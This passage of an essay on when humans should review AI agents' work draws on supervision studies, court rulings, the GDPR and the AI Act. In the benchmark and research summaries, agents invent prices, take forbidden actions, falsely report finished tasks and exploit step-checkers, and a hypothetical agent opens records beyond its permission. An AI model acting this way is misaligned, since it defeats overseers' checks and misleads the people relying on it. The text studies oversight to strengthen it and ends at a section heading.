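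In an early DeepMind study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared outcome supervision with process supervision on grade-school arithmetic problems. For outcome supervision, they had a model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on the ones with the right answer, and repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate full solutions that people had written. The two models gave wrong answers at almost the same rate, 23.5 percent with outcome supervision and 22.3 percent with process supervision.

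Human raters then read a sample of the solutions with the right answer. They found at least one wrong step in 19.8 percent of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4 percent of those from the other model. The raters often disagreed, so the gap is uncertain. If an error counts only when both raters found it, the figures are 7.9 and 4.8 percent. A check of the answers alone would have passed all of the faulty solutions.

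In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get the correct answer, 12. The false statement did no harm because the calculation didn't depend on it. In other cases, two errors may cancel out. The written steps also may not reflect how the model reached its answer, as Uesato and colleagues caution.

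Uesato and colleagues also found evidence that favours final-only review. They trained graders to predict only whether a solution would end in the right answer. The graders' scores for individual steps matched human judgements of those steps 85 percent of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answer only 77 percent of the time. Training the outcome-based model against such a grader, instead of directly against the answers, cut its rate of wrong steps from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. So software can learn a good deal about steps from results. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be true only in mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, for example if a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

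Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI made the same comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with harder problems and many more labels. They trained a grader on about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions, which people had marked as right, wrong or neutral. The grader then picked the most promising of many candidate solutions to each new problem, and its pick was correct for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9 percent, against 63.8 percent for a grader trained on final answers.

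The two graders had been trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data. Process supervision produced better results at every dataset size. They explain that a wrong answer shows only that there was a mistake somewhere, while a step label shows where it was.

Both studies are now history, and later work has complicated the picture. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from results need not be fundamentally harder. Suppose that each of the $H$ steps in a task has a hidden score and the trainer sees only the total. With enough trajectories that share some steps and differ in others, an algorithm can estimate the separate scores, much as a shopper could work out prices from a large pile of receipts that show only totals. The error in the estimate is bounded, up to a constant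 factor, as follows:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the true average total for a way of behaving $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average total predicted from the estimated scores. The number of recorded trajectories is $n$, the number of scoring functions under consideration is $|\mathcal R|$, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $C$ is large if $\pi$ often takes steps that are rare in the records. The guarantee weakens as tasks get longer, and keeping it equally tight for a task with four times as many steps takes 64 times as many trajectories, other things being equal.

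This is less reassuring for an overseer than for a trainer. The method can recover only what the total includes. If the benefits office scores each case only by whether the finding was correct, the scores will never show that the agent opened records it had no right to see, however many cases there are. The theorem also concerns what a trainer can learn from many cases, while the household wants to know about its own case.

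Fan and colleagues trained a step-checker that improved much more in mathematics than on agent tasks. During training it wrote out its reasoning, marked each step right or wrong, and predicted whether the final result was correct, but it earned a reward only for that last prediction. On a mathematics test of finding the first wrong step, or recognizing that there is none, the best version's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4-Instruct, without special training, scored 79.4. On agent tasks the same method raised accuracy only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent.

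Fan and colleagues explain the difference by how tightly steps and results are connected. Knowing which steps of a proof are valid leaves little doubt about whether the answer is right, so the answer also tells us a lot about the steps. An agent may fail because it left out an action, gathered too little evidence or explored to no purpose, and these failures may not involve a visibly wrong step. One weaker model got better at predicting bad results while getting worse at finding the faulty step.

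The most direct evidence against the third premise comes from *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), which tested three models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Success on the benchmark depended largely on whether the company's records ended up in the right state. GPT-5 then compared each conversation with the company's policies and the data the agent had seen. Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes, depending on the model, involved at least one violation, such as an invented price, a misstated policy or a forbidden action. In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 completed more tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68 percent against 61) but fewer without a violation (16 percent against 27).

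The researchers read all 131 of the suspect airline successes themselves and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent. Their method weights all violations equally, so misdescribing the baggage rules can count as much as issuing an unauthorized refund. Newer models may also do better. But even at the lowest rate, GPT-5's, a check of the final records would have missed a violation in more than a quarter of the successes.

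The result can also be hard to check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that language models acting as judges systematically miss cases where agents report success on tasks they have not completed. This is compatible with the high confirmation rate in the airline study, because Cao and colleagues checked whether the violations their judge reported were real but did not check how many it had missed.

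Step checks are still not enough by themselves. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained to score well with a step-checker can learn to exploit the checker's quirks without reasoning any better. The method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses step scores only to compare attempts that had the same outcome, so that the outcome still counts most. Waiting also has an advantage in agent tasks because, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct until its consequences appear. A caseworker may be unable to tell that a flag was mistaken until the wage records arrive. Results are good evidence about steps, but a reviewer who sees only results will miss much of what went wrong.

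### Stopping and undoing

When a court sets a decision aside, officials stop acting on it, which ends much of its effect. A fine no longer has to be paid, and a revoked licence is restored. But an agent's action often takes effect without anyone having to keep obeying it. If an agent publishes a file, strangers may copy it within minutes, and the overseer can't retrieve those copies by ruling against the publication later. If it deletes a file, the file can be recovered only if somebody kept a backup.

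Stopping an action is more promising than undoing it. A checkpoint immediately before the file is published protects it as well as any earlier check would, provided the harness detects publication as the moment to pause. The premise is reasonable for that last action, but the checkpoint does nothing about the effects of earlier ones.

Restoring a database does not solve this either. Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reading information, changing records and communicating with people, and only changing records alters the database. An airline can easily reverse a mistaken booking, but the customer who planned a trip around a price the agent invented has still relied on that price.

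### An overseer is usually not a court

The analogy is weakest on the question of who does the overseeing, which the premises so far leave out. Finality and ripeness keep American judges from intruding on work that Congress has given to another branch of government. In a 1998 case about logging in an Ohio forest, the Supreme Court explained that ripeness exists partly "to protect the agencies from judicial interference" before a decision has had concrete effects. An AI agent needs no such protection from the office that runs it, because the office chose the task and is responsible for the results. A caseworker who stops the agent halfway therefore doesn't intrude on anyone else's authority.

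Congress's oversight of agencies shows that the right time for review depends on who is reviewing. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send new rules to Congress before the rules take effect, and Congress can cancel them through a fast procedure. In 2016 the Forest Service amended its plan for the Tongass National Forest in Alaska to shift logging from old trees to younger ones. The plan did not authorize any logging, and the Service would have to choose a site, study the environmental effects and sell the timber before anyone could cut a tree.

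The Agriculture Department, which includes the Forest Service, argued that the plan was outside the Act. It relied on the Ohio case, in which the Supreme Court had held that the Sierra Club's challenge to a similar plan came too early. GAO's *Tongass National Forest Land and Resource Management Plan Amendment* (2017) rejected the comparison. The ruling was "inapposite" because it concerned a private party's right to sue, not Congress's review of rules. Congress can therefore review this kind of plan even when it is too early to challenge it in court.

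GAO repeated this position in its decision on the Commerce press release, but it still considered timing and left the planned repeal alone until Commerce had finished. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2026) explains that GAO applies something like the first *Bennett* requirement, because it looks at whether the agency has more steps to take. GAO does not insist on the second requirement, so Congress can review nonbinding guidance. This is GAO's own reading of the Act, and judges have had little chance to correct it because the Act bars judicial review.

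Earlier review is not always better, even by a friendlier or more powerful body. According to The Regulatory Review's *Misusing the Congressional Review Act as a Tool for Land Management Policy*, Congress has used the Act to rescind five federal land plans that agencies had prepared with more than 100 public meetings. Lawmakers could only strike down each plan whole, not amend it. *The Congressional Review Act* (2026), written by a supporter, defends the repeal of North Dakota's plan, arguing that federal officials had ignored the people who live near the land. The complaint that this power is too blunt seems fair whoever is right about the land, and it applies to agents too. A caseworker who can only approve or cancel an agent's plan has to accept its flaws or lose its good parts.

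Most people who oversee an agent are more like managers than courts or legislatures. American law already expects managers to act first. The Congressional Research Service notes that when judges decide whether an official's statement is final, they consider whether a superior still has to review it. A manager can approve a letter before it goes out because she is also responsible for it. She can have it reworded without showing that anybody has been harmed. Her limit is time, because every letter she reads takes her away from other work.

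An auditor usually reviews the work afterward, when he has the complete file. He has less motive to excuse the agent's steps, because he approved none of them. By comparing hundreds of cases, he might discover that the agent flags people with irregular wages far too often, which a caseworker who handles one file at a time could easily miss. He can change how the office treats next year's households, but he is too late to stop the employer from reading this year's letters. An office that wants to catch both harmful steps in time and patterns across cases needs review during the work and afterward, probably by different people.

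The judges' restraint makes more sense for outside overseers. A regulator that insisted on approving every step a company's agent takes would be making choices that are the company's responsibility, and it would usually know less about the work than the company does.

### When final-only review is still reasonable

Final-only review is still sensible for work that has a clear end and a result that is easy to test, as long as nothing leaves the system before the review. A coding agent that works on a private copy of a program comes close to meeting these conditions. The benefits agent is a poor candidate, and even a correct finding would not show that it had handled the bank records and the letter to the employer properly.

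Two of the courts' reasons for waiting apply fairly well to agents. Reviewers have limited time, and the evidence is often better later. Neither is a reason to skip reviewing the earlier steps altogether. The weakest premise is that bad steps will show up in the final result, which is most plausible in mathematics and much less so in the work people now give to agents.

The questions from the court cases are still useful, because anyone can ask whether a step settles what follows, does harm now or leaves damage that a later review can't repair. The courts' answers are less useful. A caseworker deciding whether an agent should open an inquiry into a household can give much more weight to the burden of being investigated than the justices did in *Standard Oil*, because she may need only a few minutes with the file to spare the household that burden.

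## Flags and scores that settle a later decision

If caseworkers act on nearly every flag, the benefits agent's flag in practice decides what happens to the household. Formally it is only advice, because a caseworker can investigate and find nothing wrong. Whether the flag needs its own checkpoint therefore depends on how free caseworkers are to disagree with it and how often they do. American judges have looked mainly at the freedom to disagree.

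### A wetland and a census

*United States Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co.* (2016) concerned an official label on a piece of land. Three companies wanted to mine peat on a 530-acre tract in Minnesota. The Clean Water Act forbids discharging pollutants into "the waters of the United States" without a permit. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues the permits, told the companies that the Act covered their wetlands because they were connected to a river about 120 miles away.

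The Corps can advise an owner in a preliminary finding that there "may" be protected waters on the land, or state definitively in an approved finding whether there are. The companies had an approved finding, which did not require them to do anything, and the Corps had not yet decided whether to give them a permit. The Corps argued that they could wait for that decision, or go ahead without a permit and defend themselves if the government took action.

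All eight justices ruled for the companies. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Corps had finished deciding whether the land contained protected waters. If it had found none, that finding would have bound both the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency for five years and given the companies a safe harbor. Finding protected waters denied them that safe harbor, which was a legal consequence under *Bennett v. Spear*. The finding was final even though the Corps could revise it in light of new information, as is true of many final decisions.

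The Court also thought the companies had no adequate alternative. They risked serious penalties if they went ahead without a permit, and one study had found that the average applicant for this type of permit spent 788 days and $271,596 applying.

The justices disagreed about what made the finding binding. The five-year rule rested partly on a memorandum between the two agencies, and government lawyers denied that the memorandum had this effect. Justice Kagan considered the memorandum central to the result. Justice Ginsburg did not rely on it because she thought it was enough that the finding was definitive and had an immediate practical effect. Few offices formally require staff to follow a software flag, so Ginsburg's reasoning would apply to more flags than Kagan's.

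The Supreme Court had reached the opposite result about a report in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). The census determines how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. The Commerce Secretary reports the population totals to the President, who then sends Congress the totals and the number of seats for each state. In 1990 the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas, most of them in the military, as residents of their home states, and Massachusetts lost a seat to Washington state. Massachusetts challenged the Secretary's method under the Administrative Procedure Act.

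Five justices held that the Secretary's report was not final. The President could still tell the Secretary to correct the figures, and the statute did not expressly require him to use the ones in the report. The majority compared the report to a tentative recommendation. The other four considered it final, and Justice Stevens wrote for them that the statute gave the President no substantive role in computing the census.

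The majority asked whether the President could change the numbers, regardless of whether any President ever had. That test is a poor way for an office to judge its own review process, though it may be a sensible way for judges to treat a President. A caseworker nearly always has the authority to disagree with a flag, so under this test a flag would count as a recommendation even if nobody had ever rejected it.

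### A credit score as a decision

European judges have examined how people use a score. SCHUFA, a German company, estimates how likely consumers are to repay their debts by comparing them with people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she believed were wrong.

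SCHUFA told OQ her score and broadly described how it calculated scores. It cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice to interpret the GDPR.

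Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The company's defence would have kept scoring outside Article 22. The article might still have applied to the lender, but only if the lender refused loans without meaningful human involvement.

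The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. No one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As for the effect on OQ, the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low. The Court of Justice concluded that a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

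The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand this information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. She could not get it from the bank either, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The Court therefore declined to treat the score as merely a "preparatory act".

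An AI agent can leave a similar gap inside a single office. If it passes on a risk score without the evidence behind it, the caseworker can accept or reject the score but can't explain it to the household. Even a conscientious caseworker's final review would then be poor protection, because she would lack the evidence she needs to find a mistake.

Under the ruling, credit scores are lawful only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, and the German court had to decide whether German law provided one. Unlike the rule the Court applied in the IBM case, Article 22 expressly covers significant non-legal effects. The SCHUFA judgment is therefore strong authority on automated scores, but it did not change the general rule about preparatory acts.

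The Court has since made trade secrecy harder to rely on. It ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to the authority or court concerned instead of refusing to answer.

### A test that depends on the bank

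The main objection to the SCHUFA test is that it depends on a factual finding about somebody else's behaviour. The Court of Justice did not examine the banks itself. The Wiesbaden court had assumed in its question that the recipient "draws strongly" on the score, based on its own finding about refusals. Different evidence could have changed the result.

If one bank refuses everyone below a certain score and another weighs the score alongside other factors, a score that SCHUFA calculates the same way for both would be a decision at the first bank and advice at the second. A scoring company may therefore have to learn how its customers use its scores before it knows its own legal duties. The Court also did not say how often a recipient must follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them.

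It is also hard to tell whether a score caused a refusal or only predicted it. A bank that checked every applicant's income and debts itself might turn down most people with low scores anyway. The German court found that a low score *leads* to refusal, a causal claim that a count of refusals alone can't prove. The finding covered only low scores. A bank may refuse nearly everyone with a low score and still refuse some people with high scores, so a high score may not settle the decision even if a low one does.

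Despite these difficulties, it would be worse to make the recipient's formal freedom decisive, because any company could then avoid Article 22 by sending its scores to someone who was allowed to ignore them. An office that runs its own agent is also better placed than the court in Wiesbaden, because it has both the flags and the decisions and can compare them.

The Court will have another chance to clarify the rule. Westphal (2025), in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring*, reported that a dispute between an Austrian consumer group and an online retailer over the retailer's automated credit-risk scoring had led to a reference to the Court. The case could affect credit checks and the payment options that online shops offer. If the retailer both calculates and uses the score, it can't argue that another company makes the decision. The dispute might then depend on whether losing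 a payment option affects a customer significantly enough for the rule to apply.

Sometimes a flag takes effect without human review. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

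A driver earns nothing through Uber during a temporary deactivation, so it is more than a preparatory step, even though somebody can investigate the suspected fraud afterwards. Adding a person to the process would not necessarily have satisfied the law. According to Rijo, Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review".

### Article 22 has not changed yet

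In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

Member states have been more cautious. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, a note from April 2026, describes a compromise draft that kept the prohibition and its exceptions but loosened one exception. A company could argue that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This would make some automated decisions easier to justify, but it would not affect whether a score counts as a decision.

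The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Parliament expects to adopt one in February 2027, according to a report cited in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The version of Article 22 that the Court interpreted in the SCHUFA case is therefore still in force in December 2026.

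The United Kingdom has already replaced its version. Rijo explains that since 5 February 2026, British law has generally permitted significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter limits remain for especially sensitive data, such as health information.

### The AI Act's exception for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act deals with advisory software before anyone has used it on a case. An annex lists uses that are normally high-risk, including judging whether people are eligible for public benefits. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, systems for these uses must meet requirements including accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

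Article 6(3) makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system may qualify if it does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
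- it performs a "preparatory task" for an assessment.

The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give examples of preparatory tasks, including indexing and searching files, linking data to other sources, and translating documents. Software for these tasks helps an official find or read the evidence but does not suggest a conclusion. A program that ranked applicants by how deserving they seemed would also run before the official's decision, but it could easily change the outcome.

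"Preparatory" therefore has a narrower meaning in Article 6(3) than in the court cases. The statement of objections in the IBM case was a preparatory act even though it contained the whole case against the company. Under Article 6(3), the test is how little the system contributes to the substance of the decision, and a later decision by somebody else is not enough to meet it.

The exception never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. SCHUFA's scores are profiling, and the benefits agent's flag almost certainly is too, since the agent uses a household's data to assess whether the household's declared income is plausible. The office could not avoid the rules for high-risk systems by describing the flag as preparation for a caseworker's inquiry. It would have a better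 argument for exempting a separate tool that only translated letters or sorted documents by date.

Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification either. The recitals describe material influence as an effect on decision-making "whether human or automated", so software can materially influence a decision that a person makes. And if assigning a reviewer made a system low-risk, a provider that met the Act's human oversight requirement would become exempt from it.

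The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, base classification heavily on a system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, contracts and marketing. Under the draft, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category with a line in its terms of service if the rest of its material promotes high-risk uses. If a company presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose.

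A benefits office may also take on the provider's duties itself. The draft guidelines explain that, under the Act, this can happen when an organisation changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An office that bought an agent to sort its mail and later had it assess claims would risk this. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission may also later add to or change the conditions in Article 6(3).

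The Act's approach has a practical advantage over the SCHUFA test, because a provider can classify a system before anybody has relied on it. But an office may not use the system as the provider intended. For example, staff may begin to treat a tool for sorting files as a guide to the result.

### Sorting cases or deciding them

The British Home Office, which handles immigration, faced this criticism over its visa "streaming tool". From 2015 the tool graded visa applications green, amber or red, based partly on the applicant's nationality. An official then decided each application. The Home Office defended the tool by saying that it allocated applications to staff and did not decide them.

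The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from the legal campaign group Foxglove. They argued that applicants with a red grade faced more sceptical scrutiny and were more likely to be refused. They also said the tool reinforced its own results, because earlier refusals could make a nationality appear riskier and so produce more red grades. In August 2020, before a hearing, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process. It did not accept the allegations, and no court ruled on whether a grade was in effect a decision.

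The Home Office's description may have been accurate, but it does not address the criticism. Giving riskier applications more scrutiny can be reasonable. The grade becomes a problem if the same application would succeed with a green label and fail with a red one. Comparing refusal rates for red and green applications can't establish this, because the tool may have identified real differences between them. The Home Office could have tested for this effect by giving officials matched files with different grades.

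Some public bodies' software has a published *override rate*, the share of an AI system's outputs that the responsible person changes or rejects. In 2014 Polish job centres began using a computer-scored questionnaire to place unemployed people in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change a person's profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58 percent of cases. The explanations offered included lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that legislation, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify the data used for profiling, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

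In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as a prisoner reoffending or becoming violent. The ratings inform decisions such as whether to grant parole. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the algorithm in only 3.2 percent of cases.

The number of contracts flagged in a recent American case is even harder to interpret. In 2025 an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The news organisation ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the program had marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It had read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth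 only tens of thousands of dollars.

By the time of the report, the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts. The department maintained that staff had reviewed its decisions, and the engineer agreed that nobody should act on the program's output without checking it. Staff may not have reached some of the 2,000 marked contracts yet, so the cancellation rate of about 1 percent doesn't show that careful reviewers rejected the other 99 percent. Staff might also have cancelled some of the two dozen without the program.

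### What 30 changes in 1,000 can mean

Override rates as low as those in Poland and Catalonia may mean that officials defer to the software, but careful officials reviewing very good software could produce the same rates. Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office review 1,000 flags and change 30, an override rate of 3 percent. If exactly 30 flags were wrong and the caseworkers changed those 30, they were right to accept the other 970. But if 300 were wrong, they missed at least 270.

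The override rate $r$ depends on three other quantities:

$$r = wd + (1-w)f$$

Here $w$ is the share of flags that are wrong, $d$ is the share of wrong flags that caseworkers change, and $f$ is the share of correct flags that they change by mistake. The office knows that $r$ is 0.03, but it can't work out $w$, $d$ and $f$ from that number alone.

The office can estimate $d$ by planting 100 flags that it knows to be wrong in the caseworkers' queue, without revealing which ones they are, and counting how many the caseworkers change. It leaves the planted flags out when it calculates the override rate for the original 1,000. If all 30 of the original changes were correct, the number of wrong flags among the 1,000 is roughly 30 divided by $d$.

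| Planted errors caught | Estimated wrong flags among the 1,000 | Estimated wrong flags missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 33 | 3 |
| 10 of 100 | 300 | 270 |

The override rate is 3 percent in both rows, but the caseworkers' agreement with the software is largely justified in the first, while in the second they are mostly deferring to it.

The estimates are rough, especially when caseworkers catch few of the planted errors. If they catch 10 of 100, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 5.5 to 17 percent, which would put the number of wrong flags between about 170 and 550. Even at the low end, they would have missed around 140 wrong flags.

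Somebody also has to check whether the 30 changes were correct. If caseworkers were right to clear only 15 of the 30 households, a detection rate of 10 percent would imply 150 wrong flags instead of 300. Without this check, an office could mistake careless changes for evidence of independent judgement.

The planted errors need to resemble the ones the agent makes. Caseworkers may easily notice that a flag refers to a household with no income, but miss one in which the agent counted a single payment twice. The office could use old cases in which an appeal showed that the flag was wrong, though these would overrepresent people who were able to appeal. It would also have to make sure that a planted flag never triggered a real inquiry or suspended a real payment. Airports already use a similar method, in which X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags to test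 whether security staff notice them.

Planted errors test whether caseworkers catch mistakes. To measure more directly how strongly the flag influences them, the office could have caseworkers assess a random sample of cases without seeing it. If they cleared 20 percent of flagged households without seeing the flag but only 3 percent when they could see it, the flag would be changing their conclusions in a large share of cases, for better or worse. This comparison is closer to the SCHUFA test than a count of refusals is, because it shows what officials would have decided without the score.

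Neither test covers people the agent failed to flag, since their cases never reach a caseworker. To cover them, the office would need to check a random sample of unflagged cases. This check matters most when a flag leads to help instead of an investigation, as a person's profile could in Poland.

The office can also use the results to decide where to put a checkpoint. If caseworkers catch 90 of the 100 planted errors, the office can reasonably treat the flag as advice and rely on their review before it suspends a payment, though it may still want an earlier check to spare households a needless inquiry. If they catch only 10, the office should treat the flag as the decision in practice and check it before the agent plans an inquiry, because nobody is likely to notice an error later.

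## Approving an agent's plan

After the benefits agent flags a household, it plans an inquiry, and a caseworker can approve, change or reject the plan before the agent opens any records. The value of this check depends on how much the plan determines what the agent does next. American and European law treat official plans differently because they rest on different assumptions about how much a plan determines later actions.

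### A forest in Ohio and a European rule

The Ohio logging case, the US Supreme Court's *Ohio Forestry Association, Inc. v. Sierra Club* (1998), concerned a Forest Service plan for the Wayne National Forest. The plan allowed logging on 126,000 acres, and the Forest Service expected loggers to cut about 8,000 of them over ten years. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the plan unlawfully favoured logging, especially clearcutting.

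The Court ruled that the challenge was not yet ripe. As with the later plan for the Tongass forest in Alaska, nobody could cut a tree until the Forest Service had heard from the people affected and approved a particular project. The Sierra Club could challenge that approval in court, along with the plan itself if it had helped cause the harm. The Court also had evidence that these later steps mattered, since the Service often did not carry out its forest plans in full and the Sierra Club had already won administrative appeals against particular logging projects in the same forest.

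Even so, no logging could happen without the plan, and the Court acknowledged that adopting it made logging more likely. In a comment on the ruling, Gregory argues that forest plans are ripe for review as soon as the Service adopts them, because they are binding and cause identifiable injury.

The result might have been different for other parts of the plan. The Sierra Club told the justices that the plan would also open trails to motorcycles without further study of the effect on other visitors, but it raised this too late for the Court to consider. The government did concede that if a plan let motorcycles into a bird-watching area, a court could review it immediately, since the noise could begin without any later decision.

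The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/42/EC* (2001), known as the strategic environmental assessment directive, requires public authorities to assess certain plans before adopting them. It covers plans in fields such as forestry, transport and land use that "set the framework for future development consent" and are likely to have significant environmental effects. The authority must describe reasonable alternatives, consult the public and take the results into account, but it does not have to choose the least harmful plan.

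Authorities already had to assess the environmental effects of major projects one by one. According to CORDIS's *Commission proposes improved environmental assessment system*, the environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, complained that this happened too late, often when a project was about to go ahead. The European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2001/42*, a guide for national governments, explains that by then a plan for a whole region or industry might have settled the site or ruled out the alternatives.

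Judges have enforced this strictly. In rulings excerpted in the European Court of Justice's *ECJ SEA Case Law* (2026), they held that a later assessment of a project cannot replace a missing assessment of the plan behind it. In a wind farm case, they told a national court to annul the developer's permission if construction had not started, because the permission rested on rules that nobody had assessed.

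The American ruling rests on the assumption that officials will make a real decision about each site, and the directive on the assumption that officials considering a project will mostly work within choices the plan has already made. Either assumption can be right about a particular plan. The two laws also conflict less than they seem to, because the ruling governs review by judges and the directive governs an authority's review of its own plans. The justices noted that someone injured by an agency's failure to follow the American procedure for environmental assessment can sue at once, because such a claim "can never get riper".

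Much like the European authority, a caseworker who approves an agent's plan is examining her own office's plan before adopting it. Her approval may also be the last human decision before the agent acts. Unless the harness stops the agent again later, every step in the plan can go ahead without another human decision, as with the motorcycles.

### How plan approval works

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. The user types a task, such as booking a shuttle to work, and the system asks a question if the task is unclear. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can rewrite the steps, ask for changes in a message or have the system produce a new plan. The system starts carrying out the plan only when the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept", though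 it may search the web while planning. If it later concludes that the plan no longer works, it returns to the user with a new one.

The main argument for this design is that a misunderstanding is easier to correct before the agent has spent an hour acting on it. The user may also know something the agent does not. For example, an agent asked to buy a laptop charger might plan to search Amazon, when the user knows only the manufacturer's site officially sells it.

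Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research and work with files. It answered 30.3 percent of the questions correctly by itself and 51.9 percent with help from a simulated user, a second language model that had a person's notes on how to solve each question. This large improvement doesn't show how much plan approval contributed, because the simulated user also helped during the task and supplied the final answer itself in 18 percent of cases.

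Twelve people then used the system to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices. Seven of them edited plans, usually to add personal preferences. One participant admitted to being "quite lenient on the plans" because they didn't clearly understand how the system worked. Three found it excessive to have to approve the revised plan after they had asked for a change. Zhu and Cai caution that these tests do not show whether supervision with so many approvals would stay effective over long periods or with many tasks.

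### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives figures from much wider use. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that users scrutinize plans more. That is plausible, because a plan usually arrives before the work starts, while permission requests repeatedly interrupt it.

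But a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single permission request does. If a plan involves 16 choices, and a user has an independent 3 percent chance of objecting to each one, the user would object to something in about 39 percent of plans, even if no choice gets more attention than a permission request does.

Differences of taste probably matter too, as they did for the people who tried Magentic-UI. A developer may reject a safe plan because she would organize the code differently, or because rejecting it is the easiest way to get a better draft. She has less reason to reject a routine command, and Anthropic believes most permission requests are for safe, routine commands.

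The 39 percent is therefore not the share of bad plans that users catch. Measuring that share would require planting errors, as it does with flags. Anthropic ran a similar test with 1,053 paid testers but planted dangerous commands in permission requests rather than plans.

### Whether people notice a flawed plan

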